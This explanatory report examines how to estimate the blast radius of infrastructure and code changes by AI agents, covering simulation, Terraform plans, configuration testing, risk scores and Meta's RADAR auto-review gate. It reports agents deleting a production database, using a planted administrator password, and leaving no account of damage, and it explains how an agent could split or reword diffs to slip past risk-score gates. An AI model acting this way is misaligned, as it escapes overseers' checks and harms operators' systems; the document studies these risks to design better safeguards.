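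Maps of the calls within a system have gaps, whether they are built from source code or from request logs. A tool that reads source code can miss a function that the program picks by name while it runs, and it can also include calls that never happen in practice. Request logs contain only the calls made during the recording, so they can leave out a backup service that runs once a year.

Take an online shop with six services, with invented numbers throughout. An engineer changes Pricing.

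| Service | Services it calls | Share of customer requests | Chance it degrades if Pricing fails | Share × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing | None | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Search | Pricing | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Cart | Pricing | 16% | 75% | 12% |
| Checkout | Cart, Login | 4% | 75% | 3% |
| Reports | Checkout | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Login | None | 28% | 0% | 0% |

Following the calls backwards from Pricing leads to Search and Cart, then Checkout, then Reports, so five of the six services are reachable. Counting services treats Reports as being as important as Search, so the next step is to weight them by traffic. The five reachable services receive 72% of customer requests.

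That figure overstates the likely harm because a failure doesn't pass along every connection. Search keeps a copy of recent prices and can run without Pricing for a while. Reports runs at night and retries failed calls. Multiplying each service's share of traffic by its chance of degrading, then adding the results, gives an expected reach of 20%, which the reachable set overstates by a factor of 3.6.

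The larger number is easier to defend, though, because it needs only the map and a count of requests, while the smaller one depends on estimated probabilities. If Search's copy of the prices turned out to be missing, Search's chance of degrading would rise to 100% and the expected reach to 65%.

Harm can also spread in the other direction, from a service to the ones it calls. Suppose the engineer changes Cart instead. Cart and the services that depend on it receive 22% of requests. But if a fault makes Cart call Pricing ten times as often, Pricing may slow down and slow Search too, raising the affected share to 72%. An analysis that follows only callers would miss this.

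### Simulating the effects

A simulation can supply the missing probabilities. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, describe GuardedAct, a system that checks the repairs a language model proposes for a failing service. It uses the same sum as the shop example:

B(a) = sum over nearby services s of w(s) × p(s | a)

Here B(a) is the blast radius of action a, w(s) is the traffic weight of service s, and p(s | a) is the chance that the action degrades that service. To estimate p, GuardedAct builds a copy of the system out of simple stand-in programs, replays five minutes of recent measurements, applies the repair and simulates the next 60 seconds. A service counts as degraded while its slowest responses take over 50% longer than before or its error rate is more than five percentage points higher. The estimate of p is the share of simulated time the service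 spends degraded. The sum includes only services within three calls of the target, because more distant services accounted for less than 2% of the degradation in a pilot.

The researchers ran 500 trials with five kinds of fault in a test application. When the language model acted directly, its repairs degraded 25.6% of the services that had been healthy. With GuardedAct, the figure was 5.2%. But limiting the model to five types of repair, without simulation, cut it to 14.2%, so that limit accounted for more than half of the improvement. GuardedAct also sent 35% of actions to people.

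GuardedAct's decision rule can identify the less harmful of two repairs, but not whether either is acceptable. It divides each action's blast radius by the largest one among the candidates for the same incident, then combines the result with a reversibility rating for that type of action. A restart with a third of the largest blast radius passes the default threshold, and it would still pass if every candidate were a hundred times as destructive.

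A language model that could predict a change's effects would save the work of building a copy. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,632 such predictions. Each model read an environment's history and one final action, then had to predict the environment's response. The researchers executed the actions to get the correct answers. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 49.6%.

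Saban and colleagues also sorted the actions by how far their effects spread. The models averaged 43.5% on actions that changed nothing, but only 5.1% on actions that changed at least one object the action didn't name. A blast-radius estimate most needs to capture these indirect effects. The comparison is imperfect because nearly all the items with indirect effects were synthetic tests with long histories, so a model may have lost track of earlier events rather than misjudged the spread. Several Claude models also refused many items, which counted as failures. On 952 items that combined indirect effects with a deciding event more than 40 turns back, GPT-6 Astra passed 33.5%, while the median for the other models was 2.2%. Since even the best model failed about two-thirds of these items, it is safer for now to execute the action on a copy.

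### Dry runs of infrastructure changes

Terraform, a widely used tool for managing cloud infrastructure, can preview a change without making it. Its "plan" command reads a written description of the infrastructure and a state file, which records the objects Terraform manages. It checks those objects with the cloud provider and lists what it would create, update, replace or delete. This can reveal dangers that are not visible in the diff. For example, editing one line may force Terraform to delete a database and build a new one, which the plan will list as a replacement.

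The plan covers only objects in the state file, so it omits anything created by hand. If someone has edited a managed object directly, the next plan will usually include a step to reverse the edit, even if it was an emergency fix. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025) describes a way to repair this mismatch by using a language model to work out, from the log of direct commands, how to update the written description. Agents that send commands straight to a provider, as the one at PocketOS did, create more of these mismatches.

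A plan is also useless if nobody acts on it. In February 2026, a coding agent working for DataTalks.Club, which runs online data courses, ran Terraform's "destroy" command with an out-of-date state file. The command deleted the production database and its automatic snapshots, according to *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026). The data was restored a day later from a snapshot that AWS held internally. Terraform can list everything a destroy command will remove, so a gate that searched the list for production databases could have stopped the command.

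The system may also change between the preview and the real run. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) simulates this for 16 kinds of operation, such as deleting a stored file or revoking a role. Another program may change the system after the agent proposes its action, or an earlier command may have only partly succeeded. The paper pairs each hazardous case with one in which the measurements have changed but the action is still safe. A gate that rejected every out-of-date plan would block both. A more precise gate would recheck the condition that matters just before execution, for example that no running service uses the storage volume.

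### Running real code on proposed settings

A plan may show that a timeout will fall from 30 seconds to 3, but it can't show whether the program will still work. Two research tools test this by running the program's own code.

The first, PCHECK, looks for errors in settings that a program doesn't use until long after it starts. *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that such errors made up 48% of customers' configuration problems at one storage company but 75% of the severe ones. In one case, Squid, a program that relays web traffic, had the wrong path for a helper it needed only when rotating its logs. It ran normally for days and then hung for more than seven hours.

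PCHECK takes the program's source code and its configuration file. It finds the instructions that will eventually use each configuration value and runs them at startup, with side effects, such as writing files, disabled. It reports any exception or error code as a warning. The tool caught 44 of 58 real hidden errors, including all 20 that involved a wrong format or an undefined option.

Xu and colleagues also ran the checker on 830 configuration files from forums and mailing lists. It reported 282 true errors and three false alarms, a precision of 99%. However, 188 of the errors depended on the machine running the check, such as a path that didn't exist there, and many of those settings had probably worked on their original machines. The result is still a good reason to run such a check in the environment that will use the setting.

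The second tool, Ctest, reuses a program's existing tests, which usually run with default settings. It substitutes the proposed values and runs only the tests that read a changed setting. This can catch a valid setting that exposes an old bug, which is the kind of failure Cloudflare had in December 2025. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2020) tried Ctest on 64 real failures in *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures*.

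| | Caused by a wrong value (51) | Caused by a valid value that exposed a bug (13) | Total caught (64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCHECK, at best | 41 | 0 | 41 |
| Ctest, automatic | 41 | 10 | 51 |
| Ctest, with some tests rewritten by hand | 51 | 11 | 62 |

The last row is optimistic, because the researchers already knew which settings had caused the failures when they rewrote the tests. A company would have to rewrite its tests without knowing that. In a separate trial with no rewriting, Ctest missed 300 of 1,055 deliberate errors. Three-quarters of the misses happened because the tests never triggered the error's effect or didn't check for it. Likewise, Ctest could have caught Cloudflare's fault only if some test had used the kill switch on the same type of rule.

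Slow performance is harder to catch because most tests check whether an answer is right, not how long it took. *Automated Reasoning and Detection of Specious Configuration in Large Systems* (Hu, Huang and Huang, 2020) uses the term "specious configuration" for settings that are valid but make a system unexpectedly slow.

These checks also have to be fast. Meta's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale* reports that the company's engineers and automated systems make several sets of configuration changes a second at peak times. PCHECK took less than a second on each program in its evaluation. Ctest saves time by skipping tests that don't read the changed setting. Both tools improve the estimate of whether a change will fail, but neither measures how many users a failure would affect.

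### Network verification and emulation

Network verification computes a change's reach in advance. Batfish, the best-known tool, reads the configuration of every router, models how the routers would exchange routes, and calculates where each one would send traffic. An engineer can run it on the current and proposed configurations and list the connections that would stop working. *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*, the paper that introduced Batfish, reports many violations of three correctness rules in two university networks, and the operators confirmed that most were configuration errors. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) reports that Batfish can now analyse networks with thousands of routers and other devices in minutes.

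The main weakness of model-based verification is that people have to write the model of each router's behaviour. In *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification*, Krentsel, Ye and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Google, tried the verification tool Batfish on 1,500 router configurations from a large production network. All of them failed at the first step because Batfish couldn't read some of the features they used. The researchers also surveyed 30 network engineers and found that only 30% had tried verification tools. Among those who knew of such tools, 74% named missing features as a main barrier. These shares are rough because the researchers recruited through forums and personal contacts.

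Krentsel and colleagues propose emulation instead. They run the router makers' own software on ordinary servers, load the proposed configuration, and wait for the routes to settle. Batfish then analyses the resulting forwarding tables, so nobody has to model the routers. *CrystalNet* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) had already described an emulator for Microsoft's production network. Emulation can also reveal faults that involve two makers' routers. In one incident Krentsel and colleagues describe, one maker's router sent an unusual but valid route announcement that crashed another maker's routing software.

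An emulated network can take tens of minutes to start, although later changes settle faster. It also simulates the routers' specialised hardware rather than using it, so an emulator might have shown extra routes reaching Rogers's central routers in 2022 without showing that the real machines would crash.

Little of this evidence involves agents. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) found fairly strong evidence for agents that retrieve data and diagnose faults, but much less for agents that change configurations. It also points out that a verifier can justify a gate even if nobody has shown an agent using that gate successfully.

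### Credentials and a tested undo

When an agent sends a command directly, there may be no diff or plan to analyse, but its credentials still limit what it can do. *Bounded Agents* (2026) formalises this limit. Every resource has a blast-radius rating from 0 to 1, and every agent has a ceiling. Each action uses up part of it. The agent's maximal blast radius is the set of resources that its permissions cover and whose ratings fit within what remains of the ceiling. An agent with a ceiling of 0.5 that has used 0.3 has 0.2 left, so it can't act on a resource rated 0.25. If an agent delegates work to a second agent, the second agent's set can be no larger than the first's.

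The analysis has to cover what a credential actually permits, which at PocketOS was more than the company knew, and any other credentials the agent might find. Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's password in a database table and gave agents accounts with limited permissions. The agents used the password in only 24 of 4,032 trials, but one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, used it in 20 of the 70 trials where it saw the password.

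Another bound is the share of the system that receives a change before the first health check, which depends on the delivery route. For data, the equivalent safeguard is a backup that somebody has restored successfully and that the agent's credentials can't delete. Kaya and colleagues tested this by running scripted mistakes on four databases and then attempting a recovery. The minimum backup described in each vendor's documentation recovered all the protected data, but on two of the databases, an administrator account that the mistake had created was still there after the restore.

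### Comparing the system before and after

Testing a prediction of blast radius requires a measured outcome. A state comparison provides one by recording the system before and after the agent acts and listing what changed. *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* scores damage this way in simulated email, document and code systems. It sensibly ignores the agent's own explanation. In at least 20% of the damaging trials that Kaya and colleagues ran, the agent left no usable account of the damage, usually because it ran out of turns before reporting.

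Kaya and colleagues added a recovery step, so their measure counts only protected data that the database's own tools couldn't restore. With default settings, small language models caused permanent loss in none of 432 trials on Cassandra, compared with 15% on MySQL and SQLite. Cassandra takes a snapshot before it empties or deletes a table. Loss rates ranged from 3.0% to 16.8% across models, so the choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of database.

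Even a state comparison depends on what someone decides to count as damage. In 215 of the 392 trials with a loss, only a backup copy of the orders table was missing, and one task had told the agent to remove everything not on a list that didn't include that copy. Counting only original records reduces MySQL's loss rate to 7%.

Scoring each action separately can also miss a dangerous sequence. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* reserves its highest severity level for two or more completed actions of increasing severity, such as copying data to an outsider and then deleting it.

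### A hand-set formula

ThothCTL, a tool for checking infrastructure code, combines a Terraform plan and a dependency graph into a single number. thothctl's *Blast Radius Assessment* gives the formula. Each component starts with a weighted score:

component risk = 0.30 × frequency of changes + 0.25 × dependencies + 0.20 × complexity + 0.15 × criticality + 0.10 × recent changes

The tool multiplies this by 1.5 for a deletion, 1.3 for a replacement, 1.0 for an update and 0.8 for a new object. It then combines the components:

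final score = 0.6 × average risk + 0.3 × highest risk + 0.1 × size of the blast radius

A score below 0.3 leads to automatic approval. Higher scores need a team lead, then senior management, then a change advisory board.

These weights matter a great deal, and the documentation doesn't link them to past incidents. In the invented example below, each factor has a value from 0 to 1, and both changes are updates. The last column swaps the weight for frequency of changes with the weight for criticality.

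| | Frequency | Dependencies | Complexity | Criticality | Recent changes | Component risk | With swapped weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production database | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Busy test service | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

The test service ranks as riskier under the original weights, and swapping the weights reverses the order. The changes and systems are the same in both cases, so the ranking depends on the author's guess about which factor matters more.

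Averaging also means that adding trivial edits to a plan can lower its score. Deleting the database would raise its component risk to 0.72. If that is the only change in the plan and the blast-radius term is 0.5, the final score is 0.70, and the plan needs senior management's approval. Adding nine trivial edits with a risk of 0.1 each lowers the final score to 0.36, so a team lead can approve the same deletion. Even with the blast-radius term at its maximum of 1, the score would be only 0.41. An agent could lower its score unintentionally by putting many edits into one plan.

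The size of the blast radius has little effect, since it can add at most 0.1. The tool also classes the changes it rates riskiest as "emergency" changes with immediate timing. ITIL reserves that label for urgent changes, and a dangerous change should be delayed if it isn't urgent.

A company could improve the formula by applying it to past changes and fitting the weights to the ones that caused harm, as Meta did for its risk score. Without that step, a score of 0.7 isn't a probability and shouldn't be used to calculate expected loss. ING's rules, which weren't fitted this way, ranked changes only slightly better than chance.

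### Failures that no graph records

Many serious outages come from connections that nobody had recorded. In the shop example, suppose Login and Pricing share a database server. A slow query from Pricing could overload the server and stop customers from logging in. Login is outside the reachable set, so the true reach could be 100% instead of the 72% that looked like an upper limit. Cloudflare's November 2025 outage also spread from a database permission to a generated file, a path that a service map could easily omit.

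Agents may make such surprises more common. The blog post *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) argues that agents pursue goals in ways people wouldn't expect. Hochstein, a reliability engineer, worries that an agent trying to repair a complicated failure could make it worse and keep trying while people work out what is going on.

An upper bound on a change's reach can be useful even if nobody foresees how the change will fail. If only 1% of servers have received a change, the other 99% aren't running it, whatever is wrong with it. Similarly, an agent that can't obtain any credential for the production database can't delete it directly, whatever its reasoning.

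A bound on a change's reach is reliable only if something enforces it. A dependency graph describes the connections people know about but can't prevent unknown ones. Separate accounts and staged rollouts limit what a change can touch directly, but harm can still spread through the change's effects, as it did in Cloudflare's November outage.

A bound can also be too wide to be useful. If an agent has administrator rights over the whole company, the bound is the same whether the agent fixes a comment or deletes a database. The company then has to narrow the agent's permissions or estimate the reach of each action separately.

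In Hochstein's scenario, a limit has to cover the whole series of repairs, since each attempt might look acceptable alone. The shrinking budget in *Bounded Agents* would eventually stop the agent, because every attempt uses up some of it. How soon the agent stopped would depend on the ratings people had given each resource.

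## Do risk scores work on changes written by AI agents?

Risk scores have been trained mostly on changes written by people. The diffs in Meta's 2024 test dated from 2023, before coding agents were common. Meta now scores agents' diffs as well, but Adams and colleagues don't report the share of incidents caused by those diffs that the score would catch. The evidence is therefore indirect. It comes from studies that follow agents' changes after a project accepts them, and from Meta's results with RADAR, a system that uses the score to approve diffs without a human reviewer.

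### What shifts when the author is an agent

A risk model can fail when the changes it scores differ from the ones it was trained on (distribution shift). Features that measure the author's experience are an obvious example. A person who has landed 2,000 diffs has probably learned a good deal about the codebase, but an agent can land that many in a day and may remember none of them. A company can also put a new AI model behind the same account, and the new model's changes are then scored using the old one's record.

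It is often unclear which changes an agent wrote. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for traces of agents. In data up to late 2025, it found 850,157 commits involving Claude Code, but a search for the agent's own account found only 3.3% of them. Most of the others credited Claude in the commit message. An experience feature that reads only the author field would attribute many of these commits to a person.

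Anyone can delete such a line. *Agent or Human?* (2026) tested whether a classifier could recognise agents' commits without these signatures. It reports an AUC of about 0.70 for both Claude Code and GitHub Copilot when the classifier had not seen that agent in training, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Other features keep their meaning but take unfamiliar values. The same study found that a typical Claude Code commit message has 73 words and a typical human one has 10, so a model trained on human messages would have to score messages much longer than those it learned from. A feature's meaning can also reverse. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that each extra reviewer comment was associated with 2.7% higher odds of merging for people's pull requests and 2.8% lower odds for agents'. A model that had learned the human pattern would misinterpret comments on agents' pull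 requests, although whether a change is merged doesn't show whether it is harmless.

Adams and colleagues report that the number of significant lines of code in each diff landed by a person at Meta also rose, by 105.9% in a year. But the size of agents' changes varies by agent. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared merged pull requests by five agents with human ones from the same Python projects. Claude Code and Devin changed more lines than people did and Copilot changed fewer, while the five agents taken together did not differ significantly from people. A single correction for all agent-written changes would therefore be wrong for some agents.

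Rising volume is a separate problem, because 51% more diffs, each as risky as before, cause 51% more incidents. A threshold defined as a percentage of all diffs doesn't prevent this, and it can also loosen without anyone changing it. Suppose people write 1,000 diffs a week and a company lets the safest half skip review. If agents then add 1,000 diffs a week, all riskier than any human diff, the safest half now consists of all the human diffs, so even the riskiest of those skip review. A fixed limit on the predicted probability of an incident would not loosen in this way, but it requires well-calibrated probabilities.

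### Do agents' changes cause more trouble?

Several studies from 2026 compare agents' changes with people's after both have been merged into a project. Much of their data comes from a collection of 932,791 pull requests by five agents, described in *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026). The collection ends on 1 August 2025, so its agents are much weaker than those in use in late 2026.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for pull requests that fixed a merged one within 30 days. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed individual lines of code in 182 projects over 13 months and classified the reasons for later edits. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 854,139 lines and repeated the comparison under 88 combinations of measurement choices.

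| Study | What it counted | Agents compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | Pull requests that introduced a bug, according to SZZ | About the same or slightly fewer |
| Khosravani and Mockus | Commits later reverted | Claude Code 1.1% against 1.6%; Aider 0.17% against 0.90%; OpenHands 1.38% against 1.03% |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Pull requests followed by a verified fix within 30 days | 3.68% against 2.34% |
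| Xia and Miller | Lines later edited to correct a problem | 46% higher rate |
| Rahman and colleagues | Lines later edited for any reason | Edited later for agents that people supervise to varying degrees; no reliable difference for Devin, which works autonomously |

None of these studies counted production incidents, which few open-source projects record. They also disagree, partly because of how they measured.

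Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people from the same projects and periods. Agents had a lower share of bug-introducing pull requests in all four periods, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last, where it was still tiny. The version of SZZ they used had a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.67 in an earlier test by other researchers. Errors on that scale can hide a real difference. If 10% of people's pull requests and 16% of agents' truly introduced a bug, SZZ would flag about 17% and 21%, assuming the same error rates for both groups. The agents' rate would then appear only about 19% higher than people's, when it was really 60% higher.

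Khosravani and Mockus also used a form of SZZ. For each bug fix made by a person, they checked whether an agent had made the previous commit to the same file. This happened much less often than expected from the agent's share of all commits. For Claude Code, it happened at 0.33 times the expected rate. On a sample of 357 cases, this method and standard line-by-line SZZ almost always gave the same result for whether the earlier author was an agent.

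However, the count leaves out bugs that agents fix themselves. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that people made only 27% of the verified fixes to agents' pull requests, but 89% of the fixes to people's. If both groups needed fixes equally often and agents wrote a small share of the commits, counting only human fixes would give a ratio of about

0.27 ÷ 0.89 = 0.30

which is close to the 0.33 reported for Claude Code. The two studies cover different agents, and Rahman and colleagues found that people make most later edits of all kinds to agents' code. The calculation therefore doesn't prove that the rates are equal, but it does show that the low ratio is weak evidence that agents introduce fewer bugs.

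The comparison of verified fixes is more convincing. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues had two people label a sample of possible fixes, then used a language model that agreed with human labels about as well as the two people agreed with each other. Within the same projects, the odds that a pull request would need a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for people. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.10 to 2.39.

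A 30-day window also misses bugs that are fixed later. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 212 pairs of pull requests in which the second fixed a bug introduced by the first. The median gap between the two was 88 days. If people's bugs take longer to surface than agents' bugs, or if people who use agents fix bugs sooner, a 30-day count would exaggerate the difference.

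The higher rate of corrective edits that Xia and Miller found depends on how a program classifies edits as corrective. Their program used file types and keywords, with a language model for unclear cases, and in a check of 100 commits its labels agreed closely with those one of them assigned. When Rahman and colleagues repeated the design on their own data, the result changed with the choice of classifier. In their tests, language models agreed with human labels about as well as two people agreed with each other, and keyword rules did much worse.

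Treating lines as independent can also produce a false result, because one commit may rewrite hundreds of neighbouring lines. When Rahman and colleagues treated them as independent, 15 of 22 analyses across projects showed that people or agents modified Devin's code sooner than human code. When they allowed for lines in the same project changing together, only 3 analyses showed this, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random.

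Two confounds affect nearly all of these comparisons. The first is the type of task. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents worked mostly on repetitive, well-structured jobs such as documentation and dependency updates, which are less likely to break anything. Even for one agent, the mix of tasks can differ between pull requests and direct commits. Among the changes by Devin that Khosravani and Mockus could classify, new features made up 45% of pull requests but 21% of direct commits.

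The second is review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that, among pull requests with a recorded review, people reviewed 25% of human pull requests without help from an AI reviewer, but only 8% of agents' pull requests. Less human scrutiny could let more of the agents' bugs through, and a comparison of outcomes would then wrongly attribute the effect of weaker review to the author. Xia and Miller found some support for this. Agents' code needed about 6% more maintenance relative to human code for each additional 10 percentage points of a project's changes that merged without review.

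On this evidence, knowing that an agent wrote a change shifts the estimated risk only modestly, and not always in the same direction. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also compared agents' pull requests that later needed a fix with those that didn't. Across all projects, the signals visible at merge time were nearly identical in the two groups. Within a single project, the number of commits stood out, and a pull request with ten times as many had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. A risk score for agents' changes may therefore have to account for what is unusual in each project.

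### Predicting review effort

One model trained on agents' changes looks far more accurate than anything Meta has published. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied 33,707 pull requests from AIDev. They used features available when the agent opens the pull request, such as lines added, files touched, entropy and description length. They trained the model on the earlier 80% of the data, and its AUC on the later 20% was 0.96.

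However, the model predicts which pull requests will be in the top 20% by number of reviews and comments, not which will cause harm. If maintainers set aside the 20% that it ranks highest, they catch 69% of these high-effort pull requests.

Much of the accuracy comes from the size of the change, because people have more to say about bigger changes. The number of changed lines alone gave an AUC of 0.93. When Dao and colleagues tested on projects that were not in the training data, the AUC fell to 0.65 for size alone and 0.83 for the full model, so the other features do improve the predictions. For the smallest pull requests, with fewer than 51 changed lines, the AUC was also 0.96, but only 3.5% of those the model ranked in the top fifth took high effort, again because the base rate was low.

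Review effort doesn't always match harm. Reviewers might discuss the 400-line refactor from the earlier example at length and approve the more dangerous one-line flag without a comment. About 28% of the agents' pull requests merged within a minute, too fast for anyone to have read most of them carefully. The model counts these as low-effort whether or not they contained a bug. A maintainer could use the ranking to plan review time, but it doesn't show that the lower-ranked changes are safe to merge unread.

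### Passing the threshold without lowering the risk

When a score determines what happens to a change, the change's author has a reason to lower the score, even without lowering the risk. Dao and colleagues recommend flagging complex pull requests, such as those that add more than 500 lines, and quickly rejecting those without a plan. Their program detects a plan by searching the description for text such as "plan:" or "steps:". An agent could pass both checks by splitting its work into two pull requests and adding a "plan:" heading to each description. A score that relies on the link between commits and later fixes would be just as easy to get around, because an agent can combine ten commits into one before submitting them.

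Splitting works even against an accurate score. Suppose a gate stops any change with more than a 1.5% chance of failure, and an agent has written one with a 4% chance. It splits the change into four parts with a 1% chance each. All four pass, and the chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.99⁴ = 3.9%

which is almost the same as before. Small diffs are still a good idea in general, because reviewers can read them more easily and engineers can tell which one caused a fault. The trouble comes from scoring each part as if the others did not exist. A gate could add up the risk of all diffs from the same task, provided that the agent can't also choose what counts as a task.

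An agent can also reword a change's title or test plan. The language-model version of Meta's score uses both along with the code, so new wording might lower the score of an identical edit. The more versions the agent tries, the more likely one is to pass. If each version of a harmful diff has an independent 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

An agent rewarded for landing diffs could learn to split or reword its changes because doing so gets them through, without any intention to deceive. RACER, Meta's coding agent, already retries when a build, test or code-analysis check fails. This is useful because passing those checks usually means the code has improved. Adams and colleagues don't report whether RACER can see the risk scores for its changes, or whether they looked for agents that split or reworded work to get it through. Hiding the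 score from the agent and counting its attempts would make both tactics harder.

### How RADAR decides

RADAR stands for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review. It is the best-documented case of a company using a risk score to let agents' changes into production without human approval. Adams and colleagues described it in May 2026. A diff from an AI source has to pass every stage in turn:

1. RADAR identifies the source of the diff and checks whether that source may use automatic landing.
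2. Fixed rules exclude some diffs whatever their score.
3. The Diff Risk Score must be below the limit for that source.
4. A language model reads the change and must find it safe.
5. The diff waits for a set delay, during which a person can still reject it, and then lands.

A diff that fails at any stage goes to a human reviewer. Automated tests and other mechanical checks apply as well.

The later stages depend on the first, in which RADAR separates diffs by people from diffs by bots and then divides the bots into types. A "codemod" is a tool that makes the same kind of edit in many places, such as replacing an outdated function call. Some codemods follow exact rules, and others use a language model to write each edit. A RACER "runbook" is a prepared prompt that gives an agent instructions and limits for one kind of task, such as removing dead code.

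| Source of the diff | What Meta checks about the source | Default risk-score limit | Does a language model review each diff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codemod with exact rules | The codemod itself, once | None | No |
| Codemod that uses a language model | Its configuration | Safest 20% | Yes |
| RACER runbook on the allowlist | Its record and daily volume | Safest 50% | Yes |
| Other RACER runbook | Its record and daily volume | Safest 20% | Yes |
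| Person | Role, experience and on-call duties | Safest 5% | Yes |

A diff at the 30th percentile of risk can land without review if it comes from an allowlisted runbook, but a diff with the same score goes to a reviewer if it comes from a person or a runbook that isn't on the allowlist. The looser limit for agents makes sense because an approved runbook does one narrow job repeatedly, while a person's next diff could be anything.

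Diffs written by people also follow a different route. If one passes, its author can land it immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. RADAR then applies stricter criteria to decide whether the diff can skip that later review too.

RADAR's fixed rules exclude open-source code, code covered by the US Sarbanes–Oxley law on financial reporting, and anything that already requires an extra reviewer. For diffs written by people, RADAR also checks for forbidden phrases in the code and for sensitive file names. A denylist permanently blocks runbooks that have caused incidents or work in sensitive areas. RADAR also excludes runbooks with certain words in their names, such as "test", to keep agents from altering the test system unsupervised, but this relies on people naming runbooks accurately.

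Each runbook must also have had no production incidents, few reverts, few rejections by people and a minimum number of landed diffs over the previous 60 days. If two runbooks make identical edits and one has a history of reverts, RADAR blocks that one and lets the other continue. This record takes the place of an author's experience, and it is probably more informative than a count of everything the agent has done, because it covers one type of task.

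A clean record is stronger evidence of safety when it covers more diffs. Daily caps run from 10 diffs for a new runbook to 2,000 for one with a long safe history. A runbook that lands 10 diffs a day has 600 after 60 days. At the base rate in Meta's 2023 test, 1 incident in 594 diffs, a runbook of average risk would have a 36% chance of having no incidents in those 600. At 2,000 a day, it would land 120,000 diffs and have about 200 incidents. Adams and colleagues don't give the minimum number of diffs. They also don't say whether the 60 days start again when Meta changes the model or the prompt, which could make the old record a poor predictor of future incidents.

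The caps also limit damage, because a faulty runbook can land no more than its daily allowance of diffs, and Meta can pause it before the next day. Splitting a large task into many diffs is slow under a cap of 10, but a cap of 2,000 hardly restricts it.

In the fourth stage, the language model sorts each edit into categories. Safe categories include formatting, added logging, comments and the removal of unused code. Warning signs include logic errors, security holes and large structural changes. The model must report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10 and find no warning signs. Adams and colleagues don't report how often the model is wrong at that level of confidence.

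Patel and colleagues' results suggest some caution here. They gave 11 models the original task from each of their 212 pairs, without mentioning the defect that a developer had later repaired. On average, the models completed 61% of the tasks but avoided the defect as well in only 15%. When the researchers described the defect, the average rose to 91%. The models could usually handle the problem but rarely noticed it unprompted. Adding popular code-review instructions did not help.

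This test had agents write code, whereas RADAR's reviewer examines code that another system has written. In every task, the original developer had missed the defect, so the results don't show that people would do better. But they do suggest that a model's approval is weak evidence that code is free of bugs that appear only in unusual conditions.

### What RADAR's results show

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs by the time of the paper, at up to 25,000 a day, and landed 331,720 of them. The diffs it reviewed had a third of the revert rate of other diffs and a fiftieth of the incident rate.

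If other diffs still caused incidents at the 2023 rate, one fiftieth of that rate would be 1 in 29,700, or about 18 incidents among all the diffs RADAR reviewed. The same number of other diffs would have caused about 900.

But RADAR did not prevent the other 880 or so. It selects diffs that already look safe, and most of them would have been harmless under human review too. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is "not a causal estimate". The 2023 test suggests how much selection alone can lower the incident rate. No gate acted on those diffs, yet the half that Meta's regression ranked as safer had about one-fifth of the other half's incident rate. When the language model ranked the diffs, the safer half had about one-eighth of the other half's rate.

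RADAR's incident and revert rates may also be misleadingly low because they cover all the diffs it reviewed, including about 200,000 that it did not land. Some of those probably landed later with human approval, but a diff that never lands can't cause an incident. In the extreme case that none of them landed, the rates per landed diff would be about 1.6 times as high, or roughly 1/31 of the usual incident rate and just over half of the usual revert rate.

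Engineers revert RADAR's diffs a third as often as other diffs, but RADAR's diffs cause incidents only a fiftieth as often, which works out to 6% as many incidents per revert. One likely reason is that the approved tasks and the exclusions keep RADAR away from code where a mistake would hurt many users. If so, its diffs differ from others more in the severity and reach of their faults than in correctness. Engineers may also revert an agent's diff more readily, as a precaution, because no colleague has to redo the work.

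Meta also loosened the general risk limit during the rollout, from the safest 25% to the safest 50%. Afterwards, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible diffs. Adams and colleagues give no approval rate from before the change, so we can't calculate its effect. They report that safety did not get worse, but they give incident and revert rates only for the rollout as a whole.

They also report that the median time to close a diff was "over 330%" lower than with human review, which is impossible because a 100% reduction would already bring the time to zero. If they meant that human-reviewed diffs took 330% longer, RADAR's median time was about 77% lower. If they meant 3.3 times as long, it was about 70% lower. The median time spent in review was 35% lower. Simple diffs close faster under any system, so selection probably explains part of both differences too.

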